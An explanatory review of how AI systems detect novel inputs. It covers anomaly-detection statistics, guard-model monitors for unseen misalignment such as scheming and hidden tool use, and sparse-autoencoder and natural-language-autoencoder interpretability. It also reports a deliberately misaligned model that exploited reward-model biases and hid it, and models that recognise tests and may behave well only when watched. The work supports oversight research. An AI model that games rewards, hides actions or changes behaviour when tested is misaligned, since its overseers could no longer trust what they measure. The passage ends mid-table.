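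In one example, a worse model makes a better detector. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and new inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a variance of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs flags values far from 0 on either side, and its AUROC is 0.86. A very bad model, centred far to the left, flags the values furthest to the right, and its AUROC is 0.92. If the new inputs were centred on −2 instead, the bad model's AUROC would be 0.08.

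Real models can behave this way too. When Li and colleagues deliberately made a statistical model of ImageNet activations less accurate, it got steadily better at detecting new pictures. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained generative models usually detected new images better than fully trained ones. It also finds that the paradox is strongest when the training images are more complex than the new ones, as when a model trained on CIFAR-10 is shown house numbers.

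### Mahalanobis distance

Instead of modelling pixels, many detectors measure how far an input's activations are from those of reference inputs. An ordinary distance would be misleading, because some activations vary much more than others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

distance = √((**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**))

Here **x** is the list of activations, **μ** is the average list for the reference set, and **Σ** is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. If the activations are uncorrelated, the formula divides each activation's squared difference from its average by that activation's variance, adds up the results and takes the square root.

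Suppose two uncorrelated activations have means of 0 and variances of 1 and 100. The point (3, 0) is at a Mahalanobis distance of √(9 ÷ 1) = 3 from the centre, and the point (0, 20) is at a distance of √(400 ÷ 100) = 2. The second point is almost seven times as far from the centre in Euclidean distance, but it is less unusual because the second activation varies much more than the first.

Changing the units does not change the distance, but nonlinear transformations such as *x*⁴ do. Recording the second activation in tens changes the point to (0, 2) and the variance to 1, and the distance is still 2. The squared distance equals, up to an additive constant, twice the surprisal of the point under a Gaussian fitted to the activations, so the distance is another density score and again treats the exact centre as the most normal point.

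Moving from pixels to activations helps if the network has kept the relevant differences and dropped the rest, but a classifier keeps the differences it uses to separate its own categories. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The network's training had never required it to tell cats from dogs, and its activations for the two largely overlapped. A person shown the same three categories would notice at once that a dog belonged to none of them.

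### What image detectors respond to

Test collections often differ from ImageNet in style or source as well as in content, so a detector can do well on them without recognising a new category. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built a collection to isolate differences in content. They took pictures from the larger database that ImageNet comes from and removed categories that overlapped with ImageNet's or looked too much like them. This left 31,807 images in 637 categories that are new in content but similar in style.

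The table shows the average performance of four detectors across 13 networks. The first column gives the AUROC for telling a picture of a new category from an ordinary ImageNet photograph. The second gives the chance that the detector ranks a picture of a new category as more unusual than a sketch of a familiar category. Max-Logit uses the classifier's highest raw score, before conversion to probabilities, and ViM combines the classifier's outputs with its activations.

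| Detector | New category against ordinary photograph | New category against sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.798 | 0.464 |
| Max-Logit | 0.805 | 0.410 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.318 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.648 | 0.307 |

The oldest and simplest score is the highest class probability. The best of the newer detectors had beaten it by 5.5 percentage points on an older test collection, but none beat it by as much as one point on ImageNet-OOD. Max-Logit's small advantage came from ranking misclassified ImageNet photographs as more familiar, since it ranked the new categories much as the simple score did.

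Each of the four detectors ranked sketches as more unusual than new categories more than half the time. Yang and colleagues count this as a failure because a sketch of a dog still shows a dog. But the ranking could be correct as a measure of what is new to a model, since a network trained mainly on photographs may well process a sketch unusually. Other responses are harder to defend. ViM ranked a photograph of an ostrich as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures. After the researchers zoomed in on the photograph, that figure fell to 61.6%, although the classifier was still 98% confident that it showed an ostrich.

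Yang and colleagues also applied the detectors to untrained networks with random weights. No image can be more familiar than another to an untrained network, so a sound detector should score about 0.5. The detectors did score about 0.5 on ImageNet-OOD, but they tended to flag blurred images as new and accept noisy ones as familiar. Part of the score a detector gives an image must therefore depend on the image and the network's design, regardless of training.

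Scores based on a classifier's uncertainty have a different weakness. An ordinary ImageNet photograph can contain several objects and so fit several labels, which rightly makes the classifier unsure. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty to distinguish such photographs from ImageNet-OOD pictures, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The opposite error occurred with pictures of striped textures, which the classifier labeled as confidently as ordinary photographs.

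Larger networks improve detection, but slowly. To estimate the best possible result, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on activations from both ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD pictures. A real detector could not be trained this way because it would not have the new pictures in advance. Even with a very large network trained on internet-scale data, this classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect. Real detectors did worse because they also measured irrelevant differences. Keeping only the most useful directions in the activations raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but the directions that best detected one collection of new pictures made others harder to detect.

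### Looking for unusual processing

An alternative is to check whether the model reached its output in an unusual way, rather than whether the input is unusual. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center introduced this idea, called mechanistic anomaly detection, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022). "ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

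Christiano imagines a model that predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. In all the training examples, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. In a new case, a robber replaces the diamond with a fake, and the model predicts that the cameras will still show a diamond. The predicted images are the same as before, but they no longer have the usual explanation, which is that light is reflecting off an object that has stayed in place. A method that could test whether the usual explanation holds would flag this case without any human having to think of fakes.

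This corresponds to the second sense of "new to the model", unusual processing. As Christiano notes, a model may process an ordinary input abnormally or an odd one normally. One hope is to catch a model that behaves well in training for strategic reasons and later stops. But the proposal needs a precise definition of "explanation", which ARC did not have, and a way to find explanations in large models. Experiments have mostly used activation statistics instead.

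Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested several such substitutes on models with two known ways of answering:

1. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about arithmetic, city populations and other subjects. If the prompt named "Alice", the training answers were correct. If it named "Bob", they followed an unreliable rule.
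2. They fitted each detector to the model's processing of easy Alice questions.
3. They gave the detector hard questions of both kinds and measured how well it picked out the Bob questions.

With only two names, a detector could succeed by flagging any text without the word "Alice". Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names that called for Alice's behaviour and 16 that called for Bob's. They fitted the detectors to four names from the first group and tested them on twelve others from each group. On Mistral, with Mahalanobis distance, the extra names improved detection only on modular addition, and often made it much worse on the other datasets.

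The table gives average AUROCs with the extra names. "Attributions" estimate how much different parts of the network affected the answer. The last method also had access to the unlabelled test questions.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance of activations | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Distance from the nearest reference activations, compared with their own spacing | 0.846 | 0.762 |
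| Mahalanobis distance of attributions | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| "Quantum entropy" of activations, using the test questions | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Results varied widely between datasets. Averaged over all methods, the AUROC for Llama was 0.932 on addition and 0.494 on city populations. On some datasets Llama had hardly learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was little to detect, but that does not explain the result for city populations, where Llama had learned to do so. Methods based on activations also tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Even counting the unfamiliar features found by a sparse autoencoder gave almost the same pattern as Mahalanobis distance.

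An earlier account of this work, *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, comes from EleutherAI, the research group where Johnston and Belrose work. It reports that no attribution-based method consistently beat those that used only activations. EleutherAI also plotted Mistral's activations for the population questions. Halfway through the network, the main direction of variation separated Alice from Bob, and the next separated easy questions from hard ones. A distance adds up differences in every direction, so it can rise because the model has switched to Bob's rule or merely because the question is about a smaller city.

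*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) estimates how far trusted examples can account for a model's behaviour on a new input. Instead of activations, it uses influence functions, which approximate the effect of individual examples on a model's outputs. The method detected several kinds of backdoor (hidden triggers trained into a model) in language models with an AUROC above 0.98, and it also worked when an attacker had disguised the activations. However, backdoors are an unusually clear-cut case because someone has deliberately given the model a second mechanism. The evidence for other kinds of anomaly is preliminary.

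### Can novelty scores catch new kinds of misbehaviour?

Developers often use a guard model, a second model that reads conversations and flags unsafe ones. A guard model may miss a type of failure that was absent from its training data. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked whether a novelty score could make up for this. Their benchmark is called MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

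The training data for existing guard models already covers most known failures, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They left seven kinds of failure out of this set and used them for testing. These failures are new relative to the training set, although the underlying language models' pretraining data may describe similar ones.

They combined the guard model with two novelty scores. One was the perplexity of the conversation under a model trained on safe conversations. The other was the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activations from those for safe conversations. The combined score was:

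combined score = guard score + λ × novelty score

They set λ as high as they could without missing more of the familiar unsafe conversations, and set the threshold so that the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of familiar safe ones. The table gives the percentage of unsafe conversations caught by monitors built on Google's Gemma 2 9B.

| Type of failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
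|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (attempts to get round safety training) | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery and agreement | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
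| Reported average | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |

The reported averages also include a test set of familiar unsafe conversations, and every monitor in the table caught about 91% of these. Across only the seven new failures, the average rises from 31.3% to 39.2%. Nearly all of the gain comes from failures that the guard model could already partly detect. No combination in the table caught even 10% of the conversations with insecure code or dishonest use of tools.

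Perplexity fails on the tool conversations because an assistant that calls the wrong tool produces only a few unusual tokens, like a single "cassowary" in a thousand-token text. In a flattering reply, many of the words have low probability under a model trained on ordinary, safe replies.

With a novelty score, a small monitor can perform as well as a much larger guard model. A monitor built on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 averaged 36.7% with both scores, slightly above the 36.0% of a 32-billion-parameter guard model with no novelty score. The benefit was less consistent in the Gemma family, where adding both scores to the largest model improved the average by only 0.4 points. Feng and colleagues suspect they had not trained that model well.

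They also tested whether more varied training would remove the need for novelty scores. They trained a single guard model on six of the seven failures and tested it on the seventh. For comparison, they trained six guard models, each on one of the six failures, and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. Variety itself helped with some failures and not with others. With the smallest Gemma model, the single guard caught 70% of the scheming conversations and the six separate guards caught 36%, but for jailbreaks the figures were 44% and 46%.

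### Harmless conversations in Swahili

A novelty score will also flag things that are new but harmless. To measure this, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The translation added no harmful purpose, and a Swahili speaker would presumably find most of the conversations ordinary. The table shows how many each monitor flagged.

| Monitor | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
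|---|---|
| Guard alone | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 98.4% |
| With both | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

The monitor with the best average in the main test therefore flagged almost every harmless conversation in Swahili. Adding just 20 safe Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's reference set cut the share of harmless Swahili conversations it flagged from 98.4% to 7.6%, and it still caught 44.8% of unsafe conversations on average.

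The formula suggests how so few examples could have such a large effect. Suppose that 10,000 reference conversations hardly vary in the direction that distinguishes Swahili, with a variance of 0.01, and that Swahili conversations lie 10 units away. The formula gives them a distance of 10 ÷ √0.01 = 100. Adding twenty Swahili examples raises the variance by about 20 × 10² ÷ 10,000 = 0.2, and the distance falls to 10 ÷ √0.21, or about 22. It falls because the detector no longer treats variation in that direction as rare, not because it has learned any Swahili.

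Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can easily remove false alarms once they have checked that the inputs are harmless. That is reasonable for Swahili, which someone had thought to test. But each further language, file format or writing style could need its own examples, and someone has to notice the false alarms first. The test included only harmless Swahili conversations, so it doesn't show whether the added examples would make harmful ones harder to catch.

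The same detector that flagged 98.4% of the harmless translations helped catch only 1.8% of the conversations with insecure code, though most people who understood both would be far more concerned about the code. To investigate such differences, Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of their largest Qwen guard model. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe, and several of the supposedly new failures lay near the same line. Feng and colleagues suggest that these failures may still be new, because a model's representations can lose distinctions that made no difference in its training and give different things similar activations, as in the network that could not separate dogs from cats.

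Because of such a collapse, an input can get a low score even if it is rare in the training data or obviously strange to a person. The score also depends on which model supplies the activations. In MOOD, the detector averaged 44.8% with activations from the guard model and 39.4% with activations from the original Gemma model. Neither set came from the assistant that wrote the replies, so the score reflects what was unusual to the monitor, and the assistant might have processed the same conversation differently.

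## Do models carry an internal signal of familiarity?

An observer calculates a distance or a probability about a model, whereas internal unfamiliarity depends on a signal the model itself can use. Researchers have good evidence of such a signal for names in language models, but much less for anything else.

If researchers could read signals like this for every kind of input, they would have a map of the model's own sense of novelty. Evaluators could rely on the map if it passed four tests:

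1. It holds across kinds of input, so that a signal found with basketball players also works for films, file formats and moral dilemmas.
2. It is causal, meaning that changing the signal changes what the model does.
3. It predicts failure, since evaluators mostly want to know where a model will go wrong.
4. It works on inputs unlike those that researchers used to build the tool.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

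Because of superposition, a single activation usually helps to represent many unrelated things, which makes raw activations hard to interpret. An SAE rewrites them as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, often called a dictionary. It is a small network in its own right, and researchers train it on activations that they record while a language model reads a large collection of text. The first half of the SAE calculates how strongly each feature is present and sets the weak ones to zero. The second half tries to rebuild the original list of activations, **x**:

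**x** ≈ *a*₁**d**₁ + *a*₂**d**₂ + … + **b**

Here *a* is the strength of a feature, **d** is its direction, and **b** is a constant. Training minimises:

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × number of active features

Suppose the list has only two activations, (3, 4), and the dictionary has three features: "basketball" in the direction (1, 0), "celebrity" in the direction (0, 1) and "Michael Jordan" in the direction (0.6, 0.8). "Basketball" and "celebrity" together can rebuild the list exactly, with strengths of 3 and 4 and a penalty of 2λ. "Michael Jordan" can rebuild it exactly on its own, with a strength of 5 and a penalty of λ. Training therefore favours the single, more specific feature.

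The features come without names, so a person or another language model names them by reading the texts on which each is most active and looking for what those texts share. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a feature named "Byzantine Empire" because it is active on English, French and Spanish passages about Constantinople and the Eastern Roman Empire.

### Features for known and unknown names

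Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for familiarity features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters:

1. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the models supply facts about each.
2. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest.
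3. They recorded which SAE features were active on the last token of each name.
4. They scored each feature by the share of known names on which it was active, minus the share of unknown names, or the reverse for features that signal an unknown name.

A feature that is active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85. To find general features, Ferrando and colleagues ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types. A feature that scored 0.9 on players, films and songs but 0.2 on cities would rank below one that scored 0.6 on all four.

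Some features separated known from unknown names of all four types. The table shows examples from the smaller model.

| "Known" feature active | "Unknown" feature active |
|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Michael Joordan |
| LeBron James | Wilson Brown |
| San Francisco | Anthon |
| 12 Angry Men | 20 Angry Men |
| Yellow Submarine | Turquoise Submarine |

Wilson Brown is a made-up basketball player with an ordinary name. A reader who does not follow basketball would find nothing odd about the name, but the model's activations mark it as unknown.

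The scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The features that worked for every type were concentrated in the middle layers, while those in earlier layers were more specialised and less reliable. Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

This result only partly passes the first test. The researchers selected the features for their performance on these four types of name. The features also responded sensibly to other types, but names are a narrow class of input. A clock at 2:35 or a cipher with a shift of 2 contains no unknown name for the features to respond to. The labels also depend on what the model could recall, not on how often a name appeared in its training data, so the features indicate what is unfamiliar to the model and only indirectly what is rare.

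### Rangoli and microscope images

Evidence from images is weaker. *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) tested whether two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, processed pictures of the same thing consistently. It compared pictures of rangoli and microscope images with pictures of cats, dogs and cars, using 100 of each. Rangoli, a South Asian decorative art of geometric and floral patterns, is well known to many people but is not an ImageNet category.

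For each concept, they averaged the activations just before the classifier's final step and scaled the average to add up to 1. They called this pattern, *Q*, a blueprint. They scaled the activations for each picture in the same way to get *P*, and measured the difference by Kullback-Leibler divergence:

divergence = Σ *Pₖ* ln(*Pₖ* ÷ *Qₖ*)

If the blueprint for three activations is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), a picture with the same proportions has a divergence of 0, and one with proportions of (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) has a divergence of about 0.27.

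In both classifiers, pictures of rangoli and microscope images differed from their own blueprints substantially more than pictures of cats, dogs and cars did from theirs. The classifiers also assigned each of these two kinds of image to many unrelated ImageNet labels. They did not represent the rangoli pictures as one group, although people who know rangoli would group them together.

Some of the inconsistency may come from the pictures. Rangoli designs vary a great deal in colour and pattern, and microscope images can show almost anything, so a fairer comparison would use a trained category that is equally varied. The measure also needs a collection of pictures already sorted into groups. It ignores the overall strength of the activations, so a picture that activated everything faintly, but in the usual proportions, would fit the blueprint perfectly. Ponde and colleagues did not alter the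 activations, so their result is evidence of unusual processing but does not show that the classifier uses it as a signal.

Two further comparisons suggest that the classifiers represent the difference between Indian and Turkish roads more clearly than the difference between sleeping and standing cats. Pictures of Turkish roads fitted a blueprint made from pictures of Indian roads less well than other pictures of Indian roads did. Pictures of standing cats fitted a blueprint made from pictures of sleeping cats about as well as other pictures of sleeping cats did, though most people would notice at once whether a cat was asleep.

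### Changing the signal

The evidence that familiarity features affect behaviour is stronger. Researchers test this by steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs:

**x** ← **x** + α**d**

Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. It declined to answer some of them. Adding the "unknown" direction made it decline almost all of them, while adding the "known" direction made it decline slightly fewer. When they edited the network so that no part of it could write in the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply. Steering with these directions also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player and invent facts about Wilson Brown. As a control, they steered with random features.

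These SAEs came from the base model, which had only been pretrained. Developers teach a model during post-training to decline such questions, so post-training seems to have connected an existing familiarity signal to a new behaviour.

The signal affects recall as well as refusal. Certain components, called attention heads, copy facts from a name to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. They draw more on known names than on unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction made them draw less on names, even those the model knew.

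However, the steering was about twice as large as the activations, so it shows the effect of an exaggerated signal. The effects were also smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in the smallest model.

### Unfamiliarity as the default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a different tool and found a similar mechanism in a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more interpretable replacement for parts of the model, using 30 million learned features, and traced which features promoted or suppressed others. They then tested the resulting account by changing features in the original model.

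One question was which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model apologised that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. Asked the same about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues explain the difference as follows:

1. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and an assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
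3. If the model has learned about the person, features specific to that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers.

On this account, the model treats every name as unfamiliar until something suppresses that default, so it does not have to detect that a name is new. This would explain how it can respond sensibly to names it has never encountered without any record of what unfamiliar names look like.

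The table shows what happened when the researchers changed the features.

| Question about | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Strengthen "known entity" and "known answer" | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Michael Jordan | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes gives answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan | Strengthen "unknown name" | Does not refuse |

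The last result does not fit the account, and the other changes had to be large compared with the features' natural strengths. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method satisfactorily explained about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Still, two teams found causal familiarity signals in different models with different tools, so the signal is unlikely to be a product of one method.

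### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

A familiarity signal can cause errors. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous deep learning paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on their team, it answered that it could not confidently name one. Several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

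The name had apparently registered as familiar, which led the model to answer even though it had not learned the fact. People do something similar when they feel sure they know an actor's films and then name the wrong one. An evaluator who used the familiarity signal to find risky questions would miss this question, because the name registered as familiar.

The Gemma features predict failure partly by definition, because Ferrando and colleagues defined a name as unknown if the model got every fact about it wrong. A feature that separates known from unknown names must therefore also separate success from failure on those facts. For this reason, they ran a separate test on questions that chat models had tried to answer. In an earlier model, Gemma 2B, they looked for features whose strength just before the answer differed between right and wrong answers.

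The best feature separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.732. This is a modest ability to predict mistakes, and the result covers only short factual questions. In ordinary text, the same feature is active on phrases about undisclosed or undetermined things, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

Asking a model whether it knows something is no substitute for measuring its internal familiarity signal. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown ones. Steering with the familiarity features shifted this answer only slightly.

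### What a learned dictionary can miss

Testing a familiarity signal on new material is hard because the tool that reads the signal has its own training data. Ferrando and colleagues tested their features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the "unknown" features were active more often and the "known" features less often. But song titles were among the four types of input they had used to choose the features, so this did not test the features on a new kind of input.

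An SAE learns the features that most reduce its average error on its own training text. Suppose its dictionary has room for one more feature. A common concept appears in one token in 1,000, and a feature for it would reduce the squared error by 2 each time, or by 0.002 per token on average. A rare concept appears in one token in 10 million, and a feature for it would reduce the squared error by 144 each time, or by 0.0000144 per token on average. Training will favour the common concept because its feature reduces the average error about 140 times as much, even though the rare concept's feature would reduce the error far more where that concept occurs. A feature for a concept absent from the training text would not reduce the average error at all.

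When the rare concept does appear, the SAE can only represent it with the features it has. Suppose the earlier example has a third activation, making the list (3, 4, 12), and no feature points in the new direction. The "Michael Jordan" feature still activates with a strength of 5, and the SAE reconstructs the list as (3, 4, 0). The squared error is 144 out of a total of 169, so 85% of the signal is missing, but a reader who looked only at the active features would see an ordinary mention of Michael Jordan.

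A large reconstruction error could serve as a warning, but it shows only that the activations are unlike those in the SAE's training data, not what the missing part represents or whether the model itself treats the input as unfamiliar. An anomaly score based on active features that were rare in the reference data is not an easy substitute, because it gave almost the same pattern of results as Mahalanobis distance.

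An Anthropic experiment produced a gap between what people and a model would find unusual. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) examined a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training included documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that include chocolate.

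A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained only on generic text revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the biases. In earlier work, AI agents successfully audited the model when they had an SAE trained on the same documents as the model. Researchers therefore needed to train the SAE on data that contained the concept, and an evaluator looking for something unknown may not have such data.

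In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire questions whether researchers need such dictionaries. Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons directly, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for why the neurons in a well-known image model seemed hopelessly mixed. With ordinary improvements to that model's design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. If this holds widely, researchers could look for familiarity signals without the blind spots of a second training set. But Cammarata presents the claim as a working hypothesis, and people would still have to name each neuron from examples they had thought to collect.

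### Using SAEs to find unknown concepts

SAEs have done badly in tests on concepts that researchers chose in advance. In work that Peng and colleagues review, classifiers that used SAE features did no better than simpler classifiers that used the raw activations across 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. In another comparison, on 500 concepts, four simpler methods beat the SAE. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of SAE research.

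Peng and colleagues reply that these tests measure the wrong ability. An SAE's reconstruction loses some information, so a classifier for a known concept should do better with the original activations. SAEs are more useful when researchers don't yet know which concept matters. To learn what makes people click on a headline, for example, researchers can run an SAE over thousands of headlines, find the features that best predict clicks, and then read the texts to learn what those features represent. A simple classifier cannot do this, because researchers have to choose the concept before they train it.

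This argument is compatible with the blind spots, because Peng and colleagues use "unknown" to mean a concept that the researcher could not have specified in advance. Such a concept may be familiar once revealed and well represented in the model. For example, an evaluator could use an SAE to discover that a model responds to brackets or placeholder names, which are common in text but easy for people to overlook. If a concept is instead unknown because it is new to the model or absent from the SAE's training text, the SAE may have no feature for it.

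### Descriptions of activations in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the fixed dictionary with ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model that they want to study:

1. They record the model's activations at one token and one layer.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives these activations in place of a word and writes a description of four or five short passages.
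3. The second copy, the reconstructor, which keeps only the model's earlier layers, reads the description and tries to rebuild the activations.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error and rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small error.

They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activations)

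A reconstructor that always produced the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the activations have an average squared distance of 1 from their mean and the reconstruction's average squared error is 0.3, the score is 0.7.

A description can get a high score without being true or even readable. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on text summaries written by another Claude model, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the scores to 0.6 to 0.8. Some early runs without the summaries produced garbled text even as their scores improved.

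An NLA helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Russian kept appearing in its descriptions long before the reply, and even before the word "vodka", the one obvious cue in the message. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and later found such examples. The model represented the writer as a Russian speaker, though a person would have seen an ordinary English message.

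NLAs also found the concept that the SAE had missed in the deliberately misaligned model. Although the NLA's training text was as generic as the SAE's, its descriptions mentioned reward-model bias and sometimes named the fictional Oxford study. This is the best evidence so far that such a tool can detect concepts outside its training data. But the verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it already contained some information about the study. It would not have this advantage with something new to the model itself. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention reward models.

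### Errors in the descriptions

NLAs often make false statements about the text that the model is reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage did not mention. Such errors did not become rarer with training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more reliable than details. A statement was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Removing a true statement tended to harm the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but not consistently enough to tell whether a particular statement was true.

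Researchers can check these statements against the text. They could not check a description of the model finding a name unfamiliar in the same way, because that is a claim about the model. The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it might also infer something plausible that the activations do not contain. Conversely, activations may contain information that a model cannot put into words, such as the trigger of a backdoor.

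One way to check a description is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that it would normally end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time. NLAs have also picked up signs of evaluation awareness that a model did not express, and these signs rose and fell as expected when the researchers made the model more or less likely to suspect a test.

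An NLA writes about 500 tokens to describe the activations at a single token, so it is impractical to run it on every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens. An evaluator therefore has to choose which tokens to examine, and may choose the ones that seem unusual to people.

Anthropic is nevertheless investing in such tools. Lindsey (December 2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work with earlier benefits. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what a model writes. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

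## Why do realistic tests look artificial to models, and real systems look like tests?

People who test alignment need to know whether a model can tell a test from real use. A model that can might behave well only when it suspects a test, or behave recklessly because it thinks nothing is at stake. Models also mistake real systems for tests. Both problems are hard to anticipate because the details that make a situation look artificial to a model may look ordinary to people.

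Researchers measure evaluation awareness by asking models whether they are being tested, searching the models' written reasoning for mentions of a test, and looking for a signal in the activations. These methods often give different results.

### Asking a model whether it sees a test

The most direct method is to show a model a finished transcript and ask where it came from. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, did this with 12 models, which they call judges, and 746 transcripts. Of these, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. Each judge answered up to five closed questions about a transcript, such as whether the interaction served a practical task or measured the model's performance. The transcript's score was:

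P(eval) = number of answers that indicate a test ÷ number of questions

Four such answers out of five give a score of 0.8. The AUROC for telling tests from real conversations ranged from 0.76 (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than older ones from the same company, so the leading models of late 2026 are probably better still.

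Asking a model about tests may make it suspect one. If the question adds 0.1 to every score, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. But if it adds more to ambiguous real conversations than to obvious tests, the AUROC falls. The method also assumes that the judge answers honestly, an assumption Li and colleagues did not test.

Whether a model labels a task as a test can depend heavily on the question it is asked. For tasks from two benchmarks, one of software bugs and one of professional work, GPT-5.4 nearly always answered that the interaction came from a benchmark, but when asked about the motivation behind the same tasks, it almost never answered that the aim was to measure performance. Both answers are defensible, because benchmark designers often choose tasks that somebody needed done.

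Judges also disagree with one another. One task asked for a spreadsheet of profits and losses, and mentioned that someone would also grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro called the task artificial because it mentioned grading. GPT-5.4 called it practical, reasoning that real workflows include reviews too.

Real conversations can look more or less like tests depending on which model wrote the replies. In a separate experiment, six models judged real coding conversations in which one of the same six had written the replies, with about 50 conversations for each pairing of judge and writer. The writer accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the scores, though it should have accounted for none because all the conversations were real. Every judge rated the conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use.

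The cause might have been the users' requests or the models' replies. To separate the two, Li and colleagues kept only the user's first message and paired it with either the original reply or one the judge had written. The table gives average scores for two of the six writers, with higher scores meaning more like a test.

| Model in the original conversation | With its own reply | With the judge's reply |
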